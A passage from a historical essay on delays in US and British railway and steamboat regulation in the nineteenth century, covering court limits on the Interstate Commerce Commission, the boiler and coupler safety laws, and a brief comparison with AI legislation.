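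Even so, Brewer was probably right about what Congress intended in 1887. Neither Reagan nor Shelby Cullom's committee had wanted rates written into law. Congress could have let the commission correct a single bad rate after a hearing without giving it the much larger power to draw up a national tariff, but it had not done so clearly enough that a court had to accept it.

### The short-haul rule

The short-haul rule lost its force six months later, in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Ry Co*. The board of trade of Troy, Alabama, had complained on 27 June 1892 that railroads charged more to bring goods to Troy than to Montgomery, a larger city farther along the line. The Supreme Court ruled against the town on 8 November 1897, more than five years later.

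The dispute was over the phrase "substantially similar circumstances and conditions", which members of Congress could not agree about in 1887. The Court held that competition between railroads at Montgomery made its circumstances different from Troy's. But competition was the usual reason railroads charged less for long trips than for short ones, so the exception covered most of the cases the rule was meant to stop. Gordon thinks the decision nearly destroyed the rule.

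The Court also approved the lower courts' practice of hearing new evidence. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented in both 1897 cases, complained that such decisions went far to make the commission "a useless body for all practical purposes".

### How often the commission lost

Writers usually say the commission lost fifteen of its first sixteen court cases, but they describe those cases differently. vLex's *Interstate Commerce Commission* describes them as lawsuits against the railroads, while the University of Groningen's account counts sixteen Supreme Court cases on rate rulings. Gordon counts one successful appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906. Landry and Stone, in *The Trans-Missouri Case*, say the Court upheld the commission in this period only in an 1897 case on railroads that set rates jointly. That case was a government suit under the Sherman Antitrust Act, not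 an appeal over a commission order, so their count does not match the others.

The sources agree that the commission nearly always lost, but the figure makes the Court look a little more hostile than it was. In 1896 the Court agreed with the commission about Social Circle's short-haul complaint, in a case usually remembered as a defeat for the commission. Merrill points to rulings of 1900 and 1901 in which the Court told lower judges to send a case back to the commission if they found an error of law, instead of investigating the facts themselves. The railroads may have won those cases, but the rulings protected the commission's role in deciding the facts.

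### State rates and the fair return

The states had meanwhile returned to rate-setting. Minnesota restored its commission's power to set rates in 1887, after taking it away in 1875, and Iowa gave its commissioners a similar power in 1888. Minnesota's supreme court held that the commission's rates were final and that no court could review them.

The Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul, which had refused to follow Wisconsin's Potter law, challenged a Minnesota order on the price of carrying milk. In 1890 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not set a railroad's rates without giving the company a chance to contest them in court, because a rate that was too low took its property without due process of law. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Court had told owners who disliked a price limit to seek their remedy in elections, and Justice Joseph Bradley said in dissent that the new decision practically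 overruled that case. In 1894 the Court let a federal judge block the rates set by the new Texas railroad commission. The commission's chairman, John Reagan, had spent a decade trying to keep federal regulation simple enough for courts to enforce.

*Smyth v. Ames* (1898) set the standard for judging whether a rate was too low. An 1893 Nebraska law had cut freight rates. The Court struck it down and held that a railroad was entitled to a fair return on the fair value of the property it used for the public. To find that value, judges were to consider what the line had cost, what it would cost to build now, the market price of its stocks and bonds, and its likely earnings, among other things.

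These measures could differ widely. If a railroad cost $10 million to build, would cost $15 million to replace and earns $600,000 a year, its return is 6 per cent of its original cost but 4 per cent of its replacement cost, so the same rates could be lawful or unlawful depending on the measure. Market price is also a circular test, because a cut in rates lowers a company's earnings and therefore its share price, which reduces the value on which it can claim a return. States could still set rates after 1898, but they had to defend them in federal court with figures that came largely from the companies. Harlan wrote the opinion although he had sided with the commission in the federal cases, so the justices did not simply divide into supporters and opponents of regulation.

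### The law the railroads wanted

For six years after the Maximum Freight Rate case, Congress did nothing about rates. When it then strengthened the Interstate Commerce Act, it helped the railroads enforce their own prices. Senator Stephen Elkins of West Virginia introduced a bill against rebates at the request of the Pennsylvania Railroad, according to Constitutional Law Reporter. Congress passed it by an overwhelming margin, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 19 February 1903. The Elkins Act made the railroad company itself liable for a rebate, along with the shipper who took it.

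The railroads had clear reasons to support a bill that punished both sides of a rebate. Congress had banned pools in 1887, and in 1897 and 1898 the Supreme Court outlawed the rate associations that had replaced them. The bill would give every railroad an excuse to refuse rebates. Doezema (1976), in *Railroad Management and the Interplay of Federal and State Regulation, 1885–1916*, notes that no railroad historian disputes that most executives supported it. Their support is the best evidence for Gabriel Kolko's claim that the railroads sought federal regulation, and it is much stronger than anything he found for 1887.

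### The fight over the Hepburn bill

The House passed a bill in 1905 to give the commission power over rates, but the Senate did not act on it. The commission drafted the next one, the Hepburn bill, and Roosevelt backed it. According to the National Archives, William Hepburn, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 24 January 1906 and the House passed it unamended on 8 February.

Southern and western members of Congress who spoke for small shippers wanted to give the commission wide power over rates and the courts little. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Railroad Regulation* also lists as supporters eastern merchants who feared rebates to their competitors and labour organisations that thought competition between railroads pushed down wages. But in *Letter from John Revelstoke Rathom to Theodore Roosevelt* (1905), Rathom told the president that businessmen largely opposed government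 rate-making, though he admitted that he sided with the railroads.

The railroads fought the plan hard. In a late 1905 speech described in *Wrangling with the Iron Horse*, Samuel Spencer, president of the Southern Railway, called it "commercial lynch law". He accepted that some further regulation was necessary, but said the real evil was secret rebates. He argued that rate control would be worse than government ownership, because a government that owned the railroads would at least have to bear the risks. Spencer also ran a secret campaign that placed the railroads' views in newspapers. In *Railroad Regulatory Leadership in the Progressive Era*, Doezema thinks the campaign backfired when journalists exposed it, and quotes a railroad president who dismissed his own industry's arguments as "scare crows" and "bogymen".

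The industry also argued that rates were too complicated for a commission to set. *Regulation of Railway Rates* (1905), by a man who had worked with American railroads since 1851, argued that making tariffs was not a science in the sense of organised knowledge. That was true, but it applied equally to the companies' own tariffs, so it was a reason not to let the commission set rates only if the companies' mistakes did less harm than the commission's.

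In the Senate, the railroads' main allies were conservative Republicans from the industrial North. They refused to unite behind a committee report, so Roosevelt had to accept Benjamin Tillman, a southern Democrat, as manager of his bill. The Senate then debated the bill for nearly four months.

The bill's biggest change, which almost nobody contested, was that a commission order would take effect after thirty days unless a court stopped it, and a company that disobeyed would owe $5,000 for each offence. Railroads would have to sue to block an order, so delay would now help the commission instead of the companies. The dispute was over how much a judge could reconsider when a railroad sued. One side wanted courts to decide only whether a rate was so low that it was unconstitutional. The other wanted them to decide whether it was reasonable, which Senator Isidor Rayner of Maryland said would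 let judges try cases "as if no such body as the Interstate Commerce Commission had ever existed".

Roosevelt sent encouraging messages to both sides. The senators rejected every amendment that would have set a standard for court review, then passed a bill without one by 71 votes to 3. Kolko thought historians had exaggerated the debate's drama. Merrill answers that Kolko missed what was at stake, because orders that took effect on their own would have changed little if judges could still retry every case. Merrill seems right, since senators on both sides said at the time that the controversy was about court review.

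### Uniform accounts

The Hepburn Act, which became law on 29 June 1906, let the commission replace an unreasonable rate with a maximum of its own after a complaint and a hearing. The act also dealt with the information gap more directly than any earlier law. The commission had collected annual reports since 1887, but each company kept its books in its own way. The commission could now prescribe the form of the accounts, forbid companies to keep any others, and send examiners to inspect them.

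The form mattered because railroads could record the same spending in different ways. For example, a hypothetical railroad takes in $10 million, spends $7 million on running its trains and another $1 million replacing light rails with heavier ones. If it counts the new rails as upkeep, its profit is $2 million. If it counts them as an investment, its profit is $3 million and its property is worth more on paper. The first method suits a company asking for higher rates, and the second suits one selling shares. Unless every railroad follows the same rule, a commissioner comparing two of them cannot tell whether one is less profitable or just counts more of its spending as upkeep.

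Uniform accounts could not show how much of a bridge's cost a carload of leather should bear, because no method of bookkeeping can settle that. They also did not show what a railroad was worth. The act set no standard for a reasonable rate, so the fair-return rule still applied, as the encyclopedia entry *Hepburn Act* points out. In 1913 Congress told the commission to value all railroad property, which took almost twenty years and proved of limited use in setting rates.

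### The Court retreats and Congress goes further

The Supreme Court soon decided how closely courts could review the commission's orders, a question the senators had left open. In 1907 a railroad asked it to overturn an order, arguing that the commissioners had weighed the testimony wrongly. The justices refused, holding that the weight of the evidence was a question of fact for the commission. In 1910 they said they could not set aside a lawful order merely because they thought it unwise. In 1912 they said they would look at the facts only to see whether "substantial evidence" supported the order.

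The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 filled most of the remaining gaps in the commission's powers. The railroads helped bring it about by filing for rate increases while Congress was debating the bill, which Doezema calls a serious blunder. Before the act, a company could put an increase into effect and leave shippers to complain afterwards. The act let the commission suspend an increase for up to ten months while it investigated, and made the railroad prove that the higher rate was reasonable.

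| Subject | 1887 act, as courts read it by 1897 | Hepburn Act, 1906 | Mann-Elkins Act, 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future rates | No power | Maximum rates after a complaint and hearing | Also without a complaint, and power to suspend increases |
| Commission's orders | No force until a court enforced them | In force after 30 days unless a court stopped them | Same, with appeals to a new Commerce Court |
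| Short-haul rule | Competition between railroads could excuse a breach | Unchanged | Commission's permission needed for any exception |
| Company accounts | Annual reports | Uniform accounts, open to inspection | Unchanged |

The railroads had wanted the Commerce Court in 1905, but Roosevelt had opposed it. Congress abolished it in 1913. The companies had more lasting reasons to regret the new system, because the commission held rates down until the First World War while prices and costs rose. Doezema, following the historian Albro Martin, blames the commission for starving the industry, but also admits that the railroads argued badly for a rate increase in 1910.

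### Courts or Congress

In the ten years up to the Maximum Freight Rate decision of May 1897, the courts did much of the damage to the commission's power. Congress had chosen to make the commission sue to enforce its orders, but it had not told judges to hear each case afresh. The railroad that lost in the Supreme Court in 1907 had sued under the original 1887 act, so the justices could read that act in a way that respected the commission's findings once they were willing to. They became willing because the political pressure on them had changed.

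Congress was mainly responsible for the other nine years. The Court had ruled that Congress had not given the commission power to set rates, but it had never said that Congress could not do so, and Brewer had printed eleven examples of how to do it. Congress had fixed the *Counselman* problem in thirteen months. It left the rate problem alone for nine years, although in that period it passed the law that the Pennsylvania Railroad had asked for.

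Ignorance explains little of the delay in strengthening the commission. By 1897 the defect in its powers was publicly known, a single sentence of law could fix it, and several states had tried that remedy. Constitutional limits explain more about the states, which had to satisfy federal judges about every rate after 1890, than about Congress. By 1906 Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio was virtually alone in condemning the whole Hepburn bill as unconstitutional.

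Opposition from organised interests best explains the delay after 1897, since the 1905 bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate, where the railroads' allies were strongest. But the railroads were as opposed in 1897 as in 1906, so their opposition cannot explain why they lost in 1906. Part of the answer, according to Doezema, is that freight rates had been falling since the 1870s but began to rise around 1900, just as railroads were merging into larger systems. Shippers who had put up with a weak commission while rates fell now had a reason to want a strong one, and Roosevelt had campaigned on the issue in 1904.

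## Boiler, brake and coupler laws: when the problem was engineering

Safety laws are the fairest test of the knowledge explanation, because an engineer can find out whether a boiler will burst but could not calculate the correct railroad rate. If ignorance was ever the main obstacle to a law, it should have been the main obstacle here, and the law should have followed soon after somebody solved the engineering problem. Congress faced such problems twice in the nineteenth century, first with steamboat boilers and then with the brakes and couplers of freight trains.

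### The Franklin Institute experiments

American steamboats began regular service in 1807, and the first fatal boiler accident on one came in 1816. The next year, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel on the problem. The panel recommended testing boilers and fitting each with two safety valves to release excess steam pressure, one of them locked so that the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the advice. By 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce had counted 272 steamboat accidents in the United States, with 1,921 deaths. Boiler explosions caused 886 of the deaths.

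In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help his agents. Ingham then read that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was sending out questionnaires about explosions because it could not afford experiments. He offered to pay for some experiments, at a cost of about $1,500. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes this as probably the first federal grant for scientific research.

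The institute's researchers built a small glass boiler, to watch the water inside, and a larger iron one. They also blew up boilers in a quarry outside the city. When they pumped water into an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. Many engineers had believed that the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. The researchers also found that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler, though Western steamboat men thought only a sudden rise could. The experiments disproved the theory that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. A second team measured how heat weakened iron and copper.

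The institute reported to the House in 1836 and 1837. It recommended regular inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules.

### The act of 1838

In 1832, before the experiments were finished, a House committee proposed a fairly strict bill that required a hydrostatic test of every boiler at least every three months (Mashaw 2008). In this test, an inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure well above its working level, and a weak boiler leaks or splits without the violence of a steam explosion. The committee doubted that Congress knew enough to specify how steamboats should be built, and it did not press the bill.

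The Senate passed a steamboat safety bill in January 1838, but the House did not act on it until after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April. Counts of the dead range from 81 to more than 150. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July.

The new act was cruder than the bill of 1832. When an owner asked for an inspector, a federal judge appointed one, and the owner paid the inspector five dollars to say whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The act did not require a hydrostatic test or define "sound". It relied instead on punishment after an accident. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and in a civil suit an explosion counted as evidence of the owner's negligence. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

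The act's one detailed rule about running a boiler required the crew to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. In 1840 the Senate committee said this "tends to produce the very effect it was designed to prevent". The pumps that fed the boiler usually stopped with the engine, so letting out steam lowered the water level and exposed hot metal.

### Fourteen years between two acts

The same Senate report found that some inspectors had certified boats without going on board. It proposed twice-yearly hydrostatic tests, two safety valves with one beyond the engineer's control, and examinations and licences for engineers. Congress did not enact these proposals in 1840. In January 1844 a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives again called for hydrostatic tests and qualified engineers, and would have repealed the rule about opening the valve. A member reintroduced the bill in February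 1848. On the 29th the commerce committee had it set aside and offered the House a milder bill, which added fines and two witnesses at each inspection, but no test.

The U.S. Congress finally passed the stronger act on 30 August 1852. It required a yearly hydrostatic test, a reliable supply of water whether or not the boat was moving, and inspectors with practical knowledge of hulls or boilers. The inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. The act's safety margin was thinner than those in the earlier proposals. A boiler that passed a test at 165 pounds per square inch could have run at 55 pounds under the 1840 plan and about 82 under the 1844 bill, but the 1852 act allowed 110.

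Ignorance accounts for part of the delay. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and many rivermen did not see its findings until the Patent Office summarised them in 1849 and printed 10,000 copies. The Senate committee of 1840 still wrongly attributed explosions to water flashing into steam, but it recommended the right tests, which others had proposed since 1817. It was more worried that few towns could supply competent inspectors.

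Constitutional doubt explains almost none of the delay in regulating steamboats. Mashaw finds that arguments about federal power were noticeably absent when Congress passed the two steamboat acts, since the Supreme Court had treated navigation as part of interstate commerce since 1824. The Constitution did limit the states. Alabama passed a steamboat law in 1826 and Louisiana in 1834, but in 1847 a federal court refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat travelling between New Orleans and Pittsburgh. The Senate's Windom committee later cited the steamboat acts as proof that Congress could regulate railroads.

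The owners' interests explain more. Eastern owners tended to oppose new legislation, while western owners came to want a different inspection system, in which the government would pay the inspectors. The 1852 act created such a system and, at the owners' urging, dropped the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence. Langlois and colleagues suggest that owners wanted licensed engineers partly to shift the cost of training them. The law came when part of the industry had something to gain from it, as Stigler's theory would predict.

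Disasters probably determined when the steamboat laws passed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act. That looks high, because the rates in Langlois and colleagues imply fewer than 400 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 combined. But the public had certainly noticed the explosions. *Blood and Steam* (White 2019) attributes the steamboat laws entirely to fear of sudden, random death, and denies that Americans had changed their minds about regulation.

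A British comparison supports White. Parliament passed a Steam Navigation Act in 1851, but *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) shows that explosions of boilers on land killed many people and prompted several inquiries without ever leading to regular state inspection. Although the engineering was much the same on land, a factory boiler rarely killed a hundred people at once.

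### Did the 1852 act work?

Langlois and colleagues tested the 1838 and 1852 acts using figures for the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They measured explosions per mile travelled by passengers and crew, and allowed for time, the age of the fleet and crowding. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 act. Explosions fell from about 8 per billion person-miles in the five years before the 1852 act to about 2.3 in 1853-60, a little over a third of the 6.4 expected from the earlier trend.

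The act may not have caused all of the improvement. Explosions per mile had been falling since the 1830s as builders improved their boilers, and two useful devices spread just before 1852: a glass gauge that showed the water level and a pump that worked while the boat was stopped. The researchers also tested other dates for the change. They found no effect for dates before 1852, but smaller effects for 1854 and 1856. They concluded that the law had a real effect, and that the government's research may have done more for safety in the end.

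The act also had large gaps. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* criticized it in 1853 for exempting ferries, tugs, towing boats and any steamer under 150 tons.

### What a 2026 article concludes about AI

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), in the Washington University Law Review, uses the boiler record to criticise California's 2024 AI bill. It argues that the 1838 act failed because it left crucial details for others to settle, as the bill would have done, and that the 1852 act did better by setting precise standards. It says an 1871 act completed the system by putting inspection under a central service. The article recommends regulating how people use AI as well as how companies build it, citing the later steamboat laws, which licensed crews and limited passenger numbers.

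The history supports what the article says about precise tests, but gives less support to its explanation of why the first law lacked them. Legislators had the Franklin Institute's recommendations and a stricter bill from 1832, which casts doubt on the article's suggestion that the 1838 act was vague perhaps because they lacked expertise. Precision also did not guarantee safety, since the act's most specific instruction, to open the valve at every stop, was dangerous.

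Leaving details to others was not the main fault of the 1838 act, which gave nobody the power to fill them in. Each part-time inspector, paid by the owner, decided for himself what "sound" meant. The 1852 act, which the article praises, gave a board of inspectors broad power to make rules. An AI law that leaves technical standards to an expert body with real powers is closer to the 1852 act than to the 1838 act.

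The case for central control is harder to test because explosions fell sharply after 1852, when inspectors still worked port by port, and the figures stop in 1860. The article's best evidence is the *Sultana*, a steamboat with a badly repaired boiler that exploded near Memphis in 1865, killing over 1,700 of the more than 2,400 people on board. The boat was breaking the 1852 rules, and inspectors had not stopped it.

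The comparison is weakest on testing. A boiler that holds 165 pounds of water pressure will probably hold 110 pounds of steam, so the test directly measures the failure that matters. AI developers have no test with a known margin. The article notes that OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 missed abilities that were discovered after release. Legislators in 1838 passed over an existing test, whereas a legislature that required AI companies to prove safety today would be asking for something nobody yet knows how to do in full.

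### Couplers and hand brakes

Railroads had their own deadly equipment. To join two freight cars with a link-and-pin coupler, a man stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into a pocket and dropped a pin through it. Some companies issued a notched stick for guiding the link from a safe distance. Rule books required men to use it, but ORHF, a railroad history site, calls it the stick "that nobody used". A. F. Whitney, who later led the trainmen's union, lost the ends of two fingers coupling cars this way. To stop a train, brakemen rode on the cars and turned the brakes by hand, one car at a time.

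In 1889 American trainmen died at work at a rate of 8.5 per thousand a year, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. Coupling and braking caused nearly three-fifths of these deaths. At that rate, a man who stayed in the job for ten years had about one chance in twelve of dying at work. BLET, the engineers' and trainmen's union, counts 5,623 deaths and 20,445 injuries on the railroads between 1883 and 1892.

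These deaths cost the companies very little. Courts usually denied damages if the worker had known the risk or had been partly at fault, and a company whose rule book required the stick could claim that he was partly at fault. Aldrich estimates that a death cost a railroad perhaps $200. If so, all 5,623 deaths cost the industry about $1.1 million over ten years, or roughly a dollar for each freight car in the country.

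### One standard for a million cars

A law requiring air brakes on freight trains would have been premature until about 1887, because the brakes did not yet suit long trains. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake, which used compressed air to work the brakes from the locomotive, in 1869. By 1880 railroads had fitted his improved automatic version to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*, mostly for passenger service. On long freight trains, the front cars braked before the air signal reached the rear, and the rear cars ran into them. The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who bought and repaired cars, ran trials in Iowa in 1886 and 1887, and Westinghouse then redesigned the valve. American Heritage's *Lorenzo Coffin* describes a test in which a fifty-car train, running downhill at forty miles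 an hour, stopped within five hundred feet.

Inventors patented so many coupler designs that car superintendents tended to put off choosing one, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*. Railroads also exchanged freight cars constantly, so a coupler was little use unless other companies' cars had a matching one. If a tenth of all cars had the new coupler and trains mixed cars at random, only about one joint in a hundred would have it on both sides, and a man would still have to go between the cars at all the others. Air brakes had a similar problem, because a car without an air pipe cuts off the air to every car behind it. The first railroad to convert would pay the full price and get almost none of the benefit.

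The figures fit this account. By 1889 about 95 per cent of passenger cars, which mostly stayed on their owners' lines, had automatic couplers, but only about 6 per cent of freight cars did. In 1887 the Master Car Builders had adopted a standard based on Ely Janney's design, in which two hooked iron "knuckles" lock when the cars meet. But the association could not make anyone buy it, and its members, under pressure to add cars on small budgets, tended to choose cheap cars without safety equipment. Aldrich notes that railroads began fitting the new equipment after 1888, and that it also made them more productive.

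### The Safety Appliance Act

Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and former state railroad commissioner, had campaigned for years for air brakes and automatic couplers. He drafted a state law, but the railroads ignored it. It was hard for a state to enforce such a law because so many of the cars passing through belonged to companies elsewhere. The rail unions lobbied too. The Interstate Commerce Commission could not yet set binding rates, but it could collect reports, and in 1889 and 1890 it published its first accident statistics, which gave the campaign national figures.

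President Benjamin Harrison signed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* on 2 March 1893 and gave Coffin the pen. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* lists the main requirements: power brakes on locomotives, enough air-braked cars for the engineer to control the train, automatic couplers and handholds. The act did not name a coupler design, so railroads used the industry's standard. It also let a railroad refuse other lines' cars if they lacked the right brakes, which made those cars less useful to their owners.

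The railroads had five years to comply, and the commission later extended the deadline to 1900. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) is partly right to treat the delay as a sign of the industry's overwhelming power, but the companies also had to refit about a million cars while keeping them in service, and a depression began in the year the act passed. Nearly all freight cars had automatic couplers by mid-1901.

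| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| American, all other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| British, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Aldrich's figures show that American coupling deaths fell by 55 per cent between 1889 and 1901, compared with 21 per cent in Britain. Deaths from braking fell by 38 per cent. Deaths from other causes rose, so these declines did not simply reflect a general improvement in railroad safety, and the new equipment clearly saved lives.

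It is less clear how much of this was due to the act. About three-fifths of the fall in coupling and braking deaths had happened by 1895, before the law required anything. Part of that early fall may be due to companies preparing for the deadline, part to the conversion they had already begun, and part to the depression, when railroads ran fewer trains. American Heritage reports that casualties among trainmen fell by 60 per cent the year after the signing, but the death rate Aldrich gives for 1895 was only 24 per cent below that for 1889. The law's clearest contribution was to finish the conversion, because no company could then gain by waiting for the others. It did not keep the equipment in repair. In 1904 the commission reported that a fifth of cars had defective couplers, and coupling accidents had killed about 250 workers the year before.

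### Ignorance, standards and cost

| Equipment | When people knew what worked | Need for a common standard | Who resisted paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Panel proposed tests in 1817, experiments reported in 1836-37 | None, since each boat ran alone | Owners, until the government paid the inspectors |
| Freight-train brakes | About 1887 | Strong, since air had to pass through every car | Railroads with tight budgets for new cars |
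| Freight-car couplers | In wide use on passenger trains by 1889 | Strong, agreed in 1887 | The same railroads, for which deaths were cheap |

Lawmakers' ignorance explains the delay only for freight brakes, where engineers did not know the answer either. Once engineers found it, Congress passed a law in less than six years, though the railroads took another seven to comply. An effective boiler law came fifteen years after the institute's last report.

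Railroads were also slow to adopt new equipment because they had no common standard, a cause separate from ignorance or lobbying. Even a railroad that knew which coupler was best and was willing to pay for it had good reason to wait. Once the industry had chosen a design, legislators could solve this problem by law without knowing much about couplers.

Cost mattered in both cases, which supports the interest explanation. Steamboat owners accepted the boiler law on terms that suited them, and railroads got long deadlines. The constitutional explanation fits the states, whose rules stopped applying when a boat or freight car crossed the border, but it explains little of the delay in Congress. The coalition explanation also fits the boiler law poorly. Whigs had tended to support regulation and Democrats to oppose it, yet the 1852 act passed with votes from both parties.

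## Britain's railways and the European Union's AI Act

State governments and courts were involved throughout the history of American railroad regulation, so it is hard to say how long the delay would have been without them. Britain built railways at the same time and with the same technology, but Parliament shared power with no states and no court could strike down its acts. If the American constitution caused most of the delay, Britain should have controlled its railways much sooner. The European Union's AI Act allows a similar but rougher comparison for AI.

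### What Parliament knew by 1839

Britain's first passenger lines opened in 1825 and 1830. Each company needed its own act of Parliament to buy land and cross roads. In return, the act limited the toll for using the track but not the charge for carrying people or goods, because members of Parliament expected competition to keep that down.

*Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003) describes how James Morrison, an MP and wealthy draper, attacked this assumption in May 1836. He said the first company to link two towns would take the best route, and could cut its charges until any rival gave up, then raise them again. He also thought it absurd to fix maximum charges for ever while locomotives were in their "infancy", because the public would get none of the saving if running costs fell to a quarter. Thirty years later, Illinois farmers made much the same complaint about their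 railroads' charters.

Morrison wanted Parliament to keep the right to revise each company's charges periodically. He would have preferred a permanent commission, but a recent quarrel over the commissioners who ran poor relief had made that politically impossible. MPs adopted neither idea.

In 1839 traders petitioned the House of Commons against the London & Birmingham Railway. A select committee found that one kind of competition MPs had counted on, in which many carriers would run their own trains over one company's track, could not work. A carrier with the right to put an engine on the line still had nowhere to fill it with water or set down passengers. Safety also required a single management. The committee concluded that Parliament had to control the companies' monopoly if there was no alternative to it.

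### Inspection and the missing accounts

The Railway Regulation Act of 1840 let the Board of Trade, a government department, inspect new lines. The Board set up a Railway Department staffed by a statistician, an engineer and a lawyer. An 1842 act required inspection before a line opened. William Gladstone, then a junior minister at the Board, told the Commons that the railway companies knew the 1842 bill's contents and had been discussing it with his officials, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

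Britain had compulsory safety inspection twelve years after its first intercity line opened. Inspectors certified that a line met the requirements of the act, but not that it was well built. The Tay Bridge in Scotland passed inspection but collapsed under a train in December 1879, less than two years after it opened, killing 75 people.

Efforts to control charges were much less successful. Morrison had warned in 1836 that the public could not follow "the thousand channels" through which a company might distribute its profits. The original 1840 bill would have given the government full access to companies' accounts, but MPs objected, and the act required only totals of traffic and a record of accidents.

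The department could investigate complaints about fares but could do little about them. In 1842 a Mr Langford, who travelled to London from Ponders End, pointed out that his fare was two shillings, although separate tickets to Tottenham and from there to London cost one shilling and eightpence in total. The company agreed to even out its fares, but the Board could not stop the Great Western Railway from giving one coach firm a favoured place at the station that then served Oxford.

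### Gladstone's bill of 1844

Gladstone became president of the Board of Trade in 1843. He had noticed that fares rose after railway companies merged. In 1844 companies were asking Parliament to approve about 1,000 miles of new track, which would have extended the country's network by half, and Gladstone wanted to settle the terms first.

Gladstone proposed a select committee and at first put four railway directors on it. After complaints that he was packing it, he withdrew two. By his own count, ten of the twelve witnesses on the general question were railway directors. The committee still recommended that the government be able to buy a new line fifteen years after Parliament authorised it, or cut its charges then if its profits passed a set level.

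The companies campaigned hard against the resulting bill. A deputation representing £50 million of capital asked Robert Peel, the prime minister, to postpone it for a year. Peel read the House a letter from a Deptford grocer who held shares in a railway. The railway's directors had asked the grocer to lobby every MP he could reach.

Hansard records that on 8 July opponents tried to stop the House from debating the bill. Their main argument was that MPs did not know enough about the subject. MPs had received the committee's thick volume of evidence only three weeks earlier, and one doubted that even the ministers had read it. Henry Labouchere, who had sat on the committee, replied that 29 of the principal companies had found time to condemn almost every clause. American senators who asked for more information in the 1870s may have been sincere, but the bill's opponents were mostly trying to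 delay it.

Other objections were better. The MPs Charles Buller and John Bright disliked giving ministers so much power over private companies. Peel argued that railways were changing so fast that the government needed to secure a right to intervene later. The Spectator's *News of the Week* answered that if nobody could foresee what railways would become, Parliament should not legislate permanently, and could simply put a clause in each new railway act allowing it to revise the terms after about fifteen years. That was close to what Morrison had asked for.

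MPs weakened the bill before it passed in August. The government would have to wait 21 years instead of 15 before it could cap charges, and then only on new lines that earned more than 10 per cent a year. By 1865 British railways were earning about 4 per cent. MPs also struck out a clause giving rival coaches access to station yards. The part that survived best required a daily train with seats and a roof for third-class passengers, at a fare of no more than a penny a mile.

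MPs who were not railway directors also stood to gain. In the boom that followed, promoters registered more than 1,200 railway projects in 1845 alone. Parliamentary rules barred MPs from voting directly for their own interests, but *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, a study of votes in the 1840s, finds that they got round this by trading votes. It attributes nearly a quarter of the railway bills Parliament approved to these trades.

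### From undue preference to binding rates

In 1854 Parliament banned "undue preference", which meant favouring one customer or kind of traffic over another without good reason. Customers had to take their complaints to an ordinary court.

Gladstone, by then chancellor of the exchequer, tried again in 1865, when the purchase powers in the 1844 act were about to come into force. He persuaded the prime minister to set up a royal commission, and privately favoured buying the railways and leasing them out for short periods. The commissioners reported in 1867 that they could not apply the 1844 act. Many stretches of line were older than the act, and the companies kept their accounts in so many different ways that nobody could tell which of them earned more than 10 per cent.

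The 1844 act had required companies to keep standard accounts for the three years before the government could buy their lines. The companies had broken the law, but the commissioners showed no interest in pursuing them. A House of Lords committee had warned in 1849 that no two sets of railway accounts were comparable and recommended independent audits, without result. Parliament was therefore partly responsible for Britain's information gap, since MPs had narrowed the reporting rule in 1840 and nobody enforced the stricter one that followed.

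In 1873 Parliament created a three-member commission to hear complaints under the 1854 act but gave it no general power over rates. The Railway and Canal Traffic Act of 1888 led to binding limits. It required each company to submit a new list of maximum rates to the Board of Trade, with a separate figure for loading, unloading and other work at stations. Committees had been arguing since 1840 about how to separate the charge for that work from the charge for haulage.

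The railway companies reacted before the new limits existed. In March 1889 an MP complained that some had raised rates by 30 to 40 per cent by moving goods into more expensive classes. According to Hansard, the chairman of their association answered that they had mostly cancelled special low rates, so customers now paid the ordinary rate. He said some of the special rates might have counted as undue preference. A company can obey a ban on discrimination by raising its low rates as easily as by cutting its high ones, and American shippers between big cities had reason to fear that the short-haul rule would raise their rates in this way.

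Parliament confirmed the new maximum charges company by company, including the Great Western's in August 1891, and they took effect on 1 January 1893. Many companies then raised their charges to the legal limit. After traders protested, an act of 1894 provided that if a customer complained, the company had to prove that any increase since the end of 1892 was reasonable. Congress put the same burden on American railroads in 1910.

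### What the British record supports

| Step | Britain | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Railway safety law | 1840, with compulsory inspection from 1842 | 1893 |
| Ban on unfair preference between customers | 1854 | 1887 |
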